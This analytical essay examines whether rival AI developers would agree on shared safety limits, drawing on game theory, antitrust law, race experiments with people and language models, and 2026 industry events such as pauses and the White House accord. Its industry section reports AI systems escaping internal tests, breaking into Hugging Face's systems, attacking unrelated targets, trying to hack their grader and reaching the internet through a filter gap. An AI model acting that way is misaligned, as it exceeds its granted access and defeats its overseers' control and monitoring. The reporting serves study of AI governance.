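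In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down still races while its rivals do. Failing to slow down therefore wouldn't prove that the companies only wanted regulatory capture, as Sacks claimed it would. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in July, employees of leading AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Continuing to race would reveal very little about a company's sincerity, although slowing down alone would be strong evidence of it.

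His advice also has a legal problem, because the two companies may need the exemption he wants to deny them if they agree with each other not to build superintelligence. Product liability avoids this problem, and the European Union will apply strict liability to software from 9 December 2026, so injured people won't have to prove the developer was careless. But liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay.

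### Telling profit from safety

Amodei had answered the charge of self-interest in August. According to Fortune (2026), he said it depends on "what the 'regulation' consists of" and that Anthropic tries hard to design proposals that slow down frontier companies. A rule can raise a company's profits and also prevent disasters, so a proposal that would benefit Anthropic isn't necessarily bad.

Changing the details of a rule can reveal what a company wants from it. In the audit example, suppose the rule exempts the small rival. The established company still pays 50 but no longer gains the rival's customers. If avoiding accidents through the audit is worth 40 to the company, it supports the original rule (a gain of 70) and opposes the version with the exemption (a loss of 10). If the audit is worth 60, it supports both. A company that backs a rule only when it also burdens small competitors probably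 wants the rule more for its effect on them than for safety.

An honest company could still reject the exemption if small developers are also dangerous, which they might be if they are only months behind the frontier. A better test would keep the audit for everyone and have the large companies pay the small ones' costs. This removes the competitive advantage and keeps the safety benefit.

The conditions for ending a slowdown help show why a company supports it. A company that fears disaster would want to lift the limit once safety has caught up, while one that wants to stretch the life of its products would prefer a lasting limit and have little interest in funding the research that would end it. Outsiders can also watch who chooses and pays the evaluators, and whether a company keeps to a limit after a rival passes it. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or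 large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. That claim would be much stronger evidence with figures that outsiders could check.

### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed a class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. Stan (*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026) reports that they want triple damages and a court order. The plaintiffs, who pay for subscriptions to the companies' chatbots, argue that a joint slowdown would give them less for their money. Huamani notes that they accept that each company may slow down by itself and object only to an agreement.

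The complaint relies entirely on public statements and press reports. Amodei had written that some safety discussions between companies would need a narrow waiver from competition law, though the government wouldn't have to take part in them. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and their decision to go ahead as proof of intent.

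Amodei and Altman may have disagreed less than the lawsuit implies. Altman said OpenAI could begin addressing safety without an exemption, and it can let evaluators into its offices without making any agreement with a rival. Amodei thought only some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging". A joint limit on the speed of progress is the clearest candidate.

Good motives may not be a defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that they couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. One of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. Another recalls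 a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

The law therefore makes the constraints in the lower half of the table even harder for companies to agree on. A shared testing standard can leave them competing on everything else, while a speed limit, a computing cap or a moratorium directly restricts what they produce. The features that make an agreement last, such as monitoring members, punishing cheats and sometimes paying reluctant companies to join, also make it look more like a cartel. Companies run less legal risk if each decides its own speed after observing the others, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but then none of them has made a commitment.

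The companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the companies would have nobody to ask for such an exemption in Europe.

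An exemption may not be the best remedy. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed one but thought guidance would help. The Department of Justice can, for example, issue a business review letter telling companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. The competition lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For limits on speed, a law would be legally safer than a private pact, because a company that obeys a public rule hasn't made an agreement with its competitors. Governments can also sign a treaty without an exemption.

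### Harms that no signatory covers

The parties might adopt any constraint in the table because each could prevent a harm to them. Selfish parties have no such reason to limit harms that fall only on others, and the people harmed can't make them if they have nothing to offer or withhold.

Workers are the clearest case. A company that sells AI to replace office staff profits from the job losses, so an agreement among such companies would protect those jobs only by accident. In *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier (2026) similarly objects that pauses and government screening of models neglect the larger social problems behind AI development. A government has more reason than a company to care about lost jobs, since the unemployed can vote. AI researchers have some power because they are hard to replace. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies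 signed the July statement on pacing, and a threat to resign would directly affect their employers' profits.

People who don't work for these companies have less influence over the rules. Stanger (2026) warns in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* that a few private firms are setting the terms on which citizens will read, deliberate and decide, without consulting those citizens. Companies could agree on how to prevent a disaster and still leave all of those terms unchanged. Two states could likewise ban attacks on each other's power grids but not on a third country's.

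Later generations can't influence today's developers and states by voting, buying products or resigning. A self-interested company would give no weight to a loss that falls on other people, and little weight to a distant loss of its own. If it discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, it would treat a loss of 1,000 in fifty years as equivalent to a loss of less than 9 today.

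## What people and language models do in experimental races

The five answers rest mostly on models of selfish, calculating actors. Experimenters have tested parts of them by having people and language models play games that reward risk-taking.

### People in a two-company race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play rival technology companies online. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Each received £2 and could earn up to £5 more.

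In each round, two players choose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moves a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5. Players also earn units each round. Each earns 1 if both choose safe and 2 if both choose unsafe. If only one chooses unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and a tie splits the prize.

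The winner may then lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A player who finishes behind does not face this risk. The table shows a player's expected earnings if each side makes the same choice in every round, and how often people chose unsafe from the second round on.

| Cap on the risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | People's unsafe choices |
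|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

With a cap of 10 per cent, two players earn slightly more by both racing than by both being careful. With the higher caps, the payoffs form a stag hunt. But mutual safety is fragile because players can change their choice from round to round. In a nine-round race with a 90 per cent cap, a player who chooses unsafe once against an opponent who always chooses safe will win by half a step, with only a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. That is worth about 99, compared with 59 for staying safe.

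Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful with a cap of 90 per cent than with one of 60 per cent, but the players weren't. Under the higher cap, a winner who chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time had about an even chance of losing everything. The players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played either. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and its higher figure is hard to interpret because 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other groups.

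The opponent's last move better predicted what a player would do. A player's odds of choosing unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so. This fits both the pessimists' account of how racing spreads and the fifth answer, in which rivals hold back as long as they see each other holding back.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice, but this result was barely statistically significant. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimated odds rose slightly with the lead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against treating either as causal.

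### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven language models into the same game. Each model played both companies, in ten races at each level of risk. For five of the models, the study gives a full breakdown:

| Share of unsafe choices | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
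| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

GPT-5 nano was far more careful than people at every level. The Gemini models took more risks than people when the cap was low and became more careful as it rose. GPT-5.4 nano came close to the human averages, but it hardly responded to the opponent's last move, which strongly affected people's choices.

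Claude Opus 5's choices changed the most with the cap. It chose unsafe almost every time with the 10 per cent cap and almost never with the 90 per cent cap. Its overall rate of 33 per cent implies that it also rarely chose unsafe at 60 per cent. At each level, its usual choice was the one that gives the better outcome if both sides always choose the same way. But it was playing against itself, so it never met a rival that would exploit its caution.

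People also varied more than any single model. When Pham and colleagues grouped the races by their sequence of moves, people's races fell into all eleven groups, while almost all of Claude Opus 5's and Claude Sonnet 5's races fell into two.

The researchers then ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two GPT models. GPT-5 nano chose the unsafe option 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. The racing models generally predict more danger with more competitors, but neither GPT model's rate rose steadily. This is weak evidence against the racing models, because the payoffs in each round and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of companies.

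### How the description changes the choice

A language model has no profits or territory to protect, so its choices reflect its training and instructions. Pham and colleagues told models to play an executive with one of six attitudes to risk. Changing the attitude from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. If a company let a model make such decisions, the wording of the instructions could matter more than the size of the danger.

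It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time.

Cobben and colleagues studied a wider range of conflicts in GT-HarmBench, the benchmark built from the catalogue of AI risks in the opening section. GPT-5.1 wrote and screened its 1,535 scenarios. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Two people classified a sample of 30 scenarios by type of game and agreed on 26.

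Fifteen models chose once in each role in every scenario. Overall, 39 per cent of their choices were not the best option for the two sides together.

| Game | Scenarios | Average failure rate | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 53% | 2% | 98% |
| Chicken | 379 | 23% | 8% | 64% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 43% | 15% | 80% |
| Battle of the sexes (both want to match, but on different options) | 141 | 53% | 32% | 77% |
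| Coordination (both want to match) | 180 | 20% | 8% | 50% |
| No conflict | 28 | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The models were more careful in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, as the fourth answer predicts, since a clash in chicken is the worst outcome for both players. But the differences between models were larger than the differences between games. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent. Purely selfish players would never cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, so Claude's result is weak evidence of what selfish companies would do.

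Cobben and colleagues made the models behave more selfishly by changing how the games were described. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, adding numerical payoffs to the story lowered the share of choices that were best for both sides by about 11 percentage points. When the prisoner's dilemma was presented as numbers alone, models chose the selfish option 91 per cent of the time. The third answer therefore predicts the models' behaviour well when the prompt contains only a payoff table, and much less well when it describes the people who could be harmed.

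The specific scores are already dated. The providers of Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro withdrew both models before the researchers could repeat their tests.

### A shared disaster with a known threshold

In these races, a reckless player endangers only its own winnings. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) studied a game in which a disaster hits everyone. The experiment put 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into 40 groups of ten.

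Each student could buy up to ten chips for €0.10 each and ten more for €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips in total, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

An equal share of 15 chips costs €6. A student who expects the others to buy theirs can save €5 by leaving out the five expensive chips, but then loses €15 in the disaster, so keeping the pledge is in the student's own interest. Of the ten groups that knew both the threshold and the loss, eight avoided disaster. So did all ten groups that knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20.

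In the other 20 groups, the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and a spinning wheel picked it afterwards. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05, so a selfish student won't pay €1 for it. But it is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Disaster was certain in 16 of these groups and at least 80 per cent likely in the other four, and it occurred in all four.

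The students pledged about the same in both situations. When they knew the threshold, they pledged between 14 and 15 chips on average, and 98 per cent of them bought at least as many as they had pledged. When they didn't know it, they pledged almost 16, but about four in five bought fewer than they had pledged, and the groups ended up with fewer than 80 chips on average. People can therefore make similar pledges and then act very differently, which is a reason to discount what company leaders say about slowing down.

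These results support the fourth answer under the demanding condition that people know how much restraint would prevent a common disaster. When the students knew this, fear of the disaster was enough to restrain selfish people without any punishment. Fudenberg and Koh's firms know where the safety line is, but real developers don't know which level of capability would be dangerous. The students also had no race to win, which should have made restraint easier.

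In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation survives a small amount of uncertainty about the threshold but collapses when the uncertainty passes a certain point. With the payoffs of the first experiment, the range of possible thresholds would have to be narrower than about 16 chips, for example from 142 to 158, for cooperation to survive. Even a vague threshold is better than none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a review of such experiments. Research that showed more precisely where the danger begins could therefore make AI companies more willing to hold back, even if it didn't make any system safer.

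Two of the groups with a known threshold failed because one student in each bought far fewer chips than pledged. A pact among ten developers with no margin for shortfalls would be just as vulnerable to a single defector.

### Messages, contracts and mediators

Cobben and colleagues also tested whether agreements would help six language models, adding one of five arrangements to each scenario. Without any arrangement, the models chose the best option for both sides 62 per cent of the time. A neutral mediator, who privately recommends an action to each side, raised this by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3.

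In the game of chicken, contracts and non-binding messages made outcomes worse. Models often pressed ahead when told that the other side would give way, and the share of games in which both sides pressed ahead rose from 6 per cent to 38 per cent with contracts and to 26 per cent with messages. An AI developer that publicly promises to slow down could similarly encourage a rival to speed up.

The mediator's success is limited evidence of how selfish players would behave, because a selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma would ignore advice to cooperate. The models may have followed it because they were trained to be helpful. Side payments and penalties also improved the results, which fits the second and fifth answers, but the models only read about them and didn't actually pay or lose anything.

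### Rules chosen before anyone knows their place

The first answer has the most direct experimental support, though on a different subject. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) asked groups of students to agree on a rule for sharing income before they knew their own incomes. Students first practised by choosing a rule and drawing a slip from a bag. The slip assigned them an income class and showed what they would have earned under each rule. Their pay depended on these choices and draws.

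The groups could choose to maximise the lowest income, as Rawls recommended, or the average income, which is close to Harsanyi's view. They could also maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income or limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. They managed to agree, and by far the most popular choice was to maximise the average with a guaranteed minimum.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report that 78 per cent of groups in a larger series of experiments chose a guaranteed minimum income. Under comparable conditions, all 14 North American groups and 9 of 12 Polish groups did so. In the data on individual preferences, 275 participants belonged to groups that chose this rule and 5 to groups that chose Rawls's rule. The groups disagreed more about the amount. Most set it between $10,000 and $14,000, but the figures ranged from $2,000 to $24,000.

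This suggests that if rival AI developers didn't know who would lead, they would let the winner keep most of the prize but guarantee the others something, perhaps a share of profits. They might still argue for a long time about the size of the guarantee.

However, the students were choosing how to divide income, and none of their options carried a risk of disaster. A lottery also put them all in the same position, whereas the head of an AI company usually has some idea of the company's chances.

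### From the laboratory to boards and governments

The stakes in all these experiments were tiny compared with those of an AI race. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game with a 90 per cent cap, two players who always chose unsafe would each earn only about £1 less on average than two who were always careful. Stakes this small could bias the results in either direction, and we don't know which. The experiments may overstate how much companies would race, because people may gamble with £1 for fun, or how much they would cooperate, because people may be more generous when it costs them so little.

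Boards and governments also decide differently from individuals. They have advisers and time to deliberate, but shareholders or voters may punish them for falling behind, whereas students who buy too few chips in an experiment don't risk losing their jobs.

Players in the race game could see each other's last move, position and accumulated risk after every round. Real developers can hide much of their work, so they would probably copy each other's caution less than the players did.

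The most important difference is who bears the risk. In the race game, a careful loser keeps its earnings whatever the winner does. If the disaster struck both players, each would have a reason to want the other to be careful, which would make an agreement more valuable. But a reckless rival could still ruin a careful player, which would make restraint less attractive without an agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg's game has a shared disaster but no winner, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

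The missing experiment would combine the two. Four players would race for a prize, and each unsafe choice would add to the risk of crossing an unknown threshold, beyond which a disaster would ruin them all. The players could sign an agreement to limit unsafe choices and each put down a deposit. Any player caught cheating by inspectors would lose theirs. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend testing several of these elements, including commitment, monitoring and a coordinated slowdown.

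Some groups would vote on the limit before learning who had a head start, and others afterwards. If the first answer is right, the early groups would sign more often. Allowing payments between players in some of the late groups would test whether followers can buy the leader's consent. The experimenters could also set the chance of detection just above or just below the level at which cheating stops being profitable. If players kept to the limit equally well in both cases, they would be doing so for some reason other than fear of punishment. The players should include executives and officials as well as students, with sums at stake large enough that they would mind losing them.

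## What AI companies have agreed to and done

The conduct of AI companies since 2023 gives some evidence of whether self-interested developers would agree on shared safety constraints. The leading companies have signed joint promises, and two of them have stopped some of their own work without waiting for the others. This evidence is weaker than a controlled test, which nobody has run, because the companies' leaders aren't purely self-interested and outsiders see little of what happens inside the companies. But it does show which limits the rivals accepted together and which they adopted alone.

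### Promises with a way out

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their systems before release, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several countries, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks defining the levels at which risks become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. Each company set its own thresholds, no company faced a penalty for breaking its commitments, and some published no framework by the deadline.

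Some frameworks also let a company relax its rules if a competitor doesn't follow similar ones. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce the adjustment. Anthropic's framework had a similar provision. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short. TIME reported that the company would now delay development only if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

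A purely selfish company would write promises like these. Threatening to relax safety standards if others do can deter cheating, as in the repeated games of the third and fifth answers, but a mistaken suspicion could lower standards across the industry. Anthropic's condition about leading fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team needs a lead to take care without falling behind. But if every company promised caution only when it was ahead, and each believed that another was ahead, none would have to slow down.

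By June 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for laws on AI. In the same month that it made its conditional offer to pause, Anthropic wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and asked for binding federal rules. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had worked out the part that would override state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which the rest depended. The proposal would therefore free companies from state rules before giving anyone a way to check on them.

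### The employees' statement and the Hugging Face incident

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the American government for slowdown tools, but didn't ask their employers to slow down.

One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. In a stag hunt, a company has more reason to trust its competitors to hold back if it learns that their chief scientists share its worries. But the signatories gave up very little by signing, and their published comments were personal, so the statement committed no company to anything. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment that no actor was willing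 to stop unilaterally.

The same month, an unreleased OpenAI system broke out of an internal test of its hacking skills and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Yang reports in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* that researchers took about a week to discover what had happened. Pachocki said that OpenAI already had tools that could have detected the system's intentions, but didn't use them in this test because it underestimated the system.

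Amodei was struck that the agents, as a group, attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. In July, his own company, Anthropic, disclosed three intrusions by its models.

### OpenAI stops training twice

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

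The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error after its initial training on text. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI stopped this training for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Some of the work had restarted by the time of the announcement, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run. It was also extending its monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The monitoring would continue after the pause and, by OpenAI's estimate, use about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it watched.

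Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones. By 11 September, within four weeks of the announcement, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, the model that had helped to prompt the pause.

The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, a research model found a gap in the filter that blocked its internet access and used the gap to query an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

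This time, OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and all use of its most capable models with tools. It also abandoned the model involved and planned a new training run. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the September escape to a configuration error that gave the model limited internet access.

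Both pauses delayed OpenAI in a close race, and it didn't require a competitor to pause too. They are limited evidence against the pessimists, however, because OpenAI had reasons to stop whatever its competitors did. Its models had broken into another company's systems, the Senate was investigating, and another escape could have led to lawsuits or a forced shutdown. Stopping until it had repaired the containment was probably in its own interest, as in the harmony game. The pauses therefore show that a company will stop for a danger when it might suffer the consequences itself. It would be stronger evidence of restraint if a company slowed down because of a danger to everyone, with no accident of its own to repair.

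### Nine hours in September

Altman was already thinking about a joint pause before Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that at a recent staff meeting Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. A letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September had made a similar proposal, asking all frontier developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify.

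Amodei's essay appeared on the morning of 12 September. Berkowitz records that Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

The four leaders endorsed a pace for AI progress without defining it, which left most of the agreement unsettled. Amodei had proposed three steps: evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. The second would include common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, but none of the four leaders named a speed, a starting date or a share of computing power to give up. Their endorsement resembled the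 pledges that students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment made without knowing the threshold.

In their safety talks that month, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google faced less legal risk in discussing common standards than in discussing speed. Their next public agreement was also on standards.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. The accord calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

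- *Internal controls* that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that prevent it from hacking systems in unintended ways.
- *An internal team* that checks whether those controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems it finds.
- *An outside auditor or evaluator* that makes its own assessment of the controls.
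- *An independent committee of the board* that receives reports from all of these and sees that the company acts on them.

The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord allows for later laws but creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them.

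Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. For those practices, the accord requires nothing new. It could still be useful, because a company that later drops its outside auditor will visibly break a promise to the president. But a company can keep all four layers and still develop AI as fast as it likes.

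The accord closely fits the earlier ranking of constraints. The rivals accepted audits and controls on obviously dangerous abilities, but left out speed limits, caps on computing power and any moratorium. They also left out an easier item, a duty to tell competitors about incidents. The accord's reports go to each company's own board. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, whose leading researchers had signed the July statement, were not among the six companies, and neither was any Chinese developer.

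Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu, and Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. The same day, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant.

### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

The most specific commitments came on 30 November, in Amodei's second essay on pacing. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He also wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators without such a law, giving them access similar to an employee's.

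Anthropic had also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay of at least six weeks was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted it. Amodei says in Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that the company will extend the delay if its safety and security aren't good enough by January.

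Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest competitor, the delay would use up nearly half of its lead. He put the lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so six weeks would be an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

Whether Anthropic gave up that much depends on what it did with the time. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Archimedes asks whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and moved the computing power to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. RogerDearnaley replies that the essay describes other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. A third commenter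 thinks an employee would expose the company if the pause were a cover for racing. The embedded evaluators could settle this by publishing how much computing power went to capability research before and during the delay.

Anthropic's other new commitment is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Reuters attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to balance safety against investors' demands, and says Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

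The wait delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research *a* times as fast. Over a wait of *w* days, the company misses out on extra work that would take *w*(*a* − 1) days at the old speed. With the new model, that work takes *w*(1 − 1/*a*) days, which is the delay. The table gives this delay for each new model.

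| How fast research goes with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Five times as fast | 11.2 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The rule is therefore a small burden on a company while AI contributes little to its own development, and a larger one as the danger it addresses grows. The length of the wait also matters. If a company finishes a new frontier model every three months, a 90-day wait means that each model starts helping with research only when its successor is about to appear, so self-improvement always runs a generation behind. With a 14-day wait, each model can help with research for most of the three months.

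The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is far too small. Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Six waits would delay those capabilities by at most 84 days, or by 42 if each model doubled the speed of research. In his first essay, Amodei wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it bought "even an extra year or two". The company has so far gained a small fraction of that time. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and a first small step. A company that waited a year alone would probably lose its place at the frontier.

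Anthropic's investors didn't seem to mind the delay. The company had gone public on 19 November. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that its shares, which had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the essay. Shares move for many reasons, but the rise suggests that investors didn't see the delay as a serious commercial sacrifice. Some may have thought better security made the company more valuable, or that the limits would eventually bind its competitors.

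### Whether development slowed

Companies kept releasing new models after the September endorsements. Google released its Gemini 4 series, and in late October Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its Intelligence Index. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked second in November. But companies start training a model long before they release it, so a company that slowed its research in September could still have released several models by December. OpenAI had similarly launched GPT-6 Astra soon after its first pause.

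Pretraining loss gives an earlier signal. It measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower loss means a better model. On 22 November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from these figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual relationship between computing power and loss would have suggested a slower decline.

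This shows that OpenAI was speeding up for much of the year in which its leaders began to talk about pacing. It doesn't show that they broke a promise, because most of the period came before 12 September and the figures cover only one company. A company could also slow down considerably and still look fast, since if OpenAI cut its rate of improvement by a fifth, loss would still be falling 5.6 times as fast as before 2026. A fair test would compare the months before and after September at several companies, and would separate the loss achieved by new models from improvements in models already under way.

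If Anthropic's progress has sped up as much as OpenAI's, a six-week delay now holds back about as much progress as a 42-week delay would have at the earlier rate. That makes the delay a larger sacrifice. It also makes the delay harder to sustain, because a competitor that carries on will gain just as much in the meantime.

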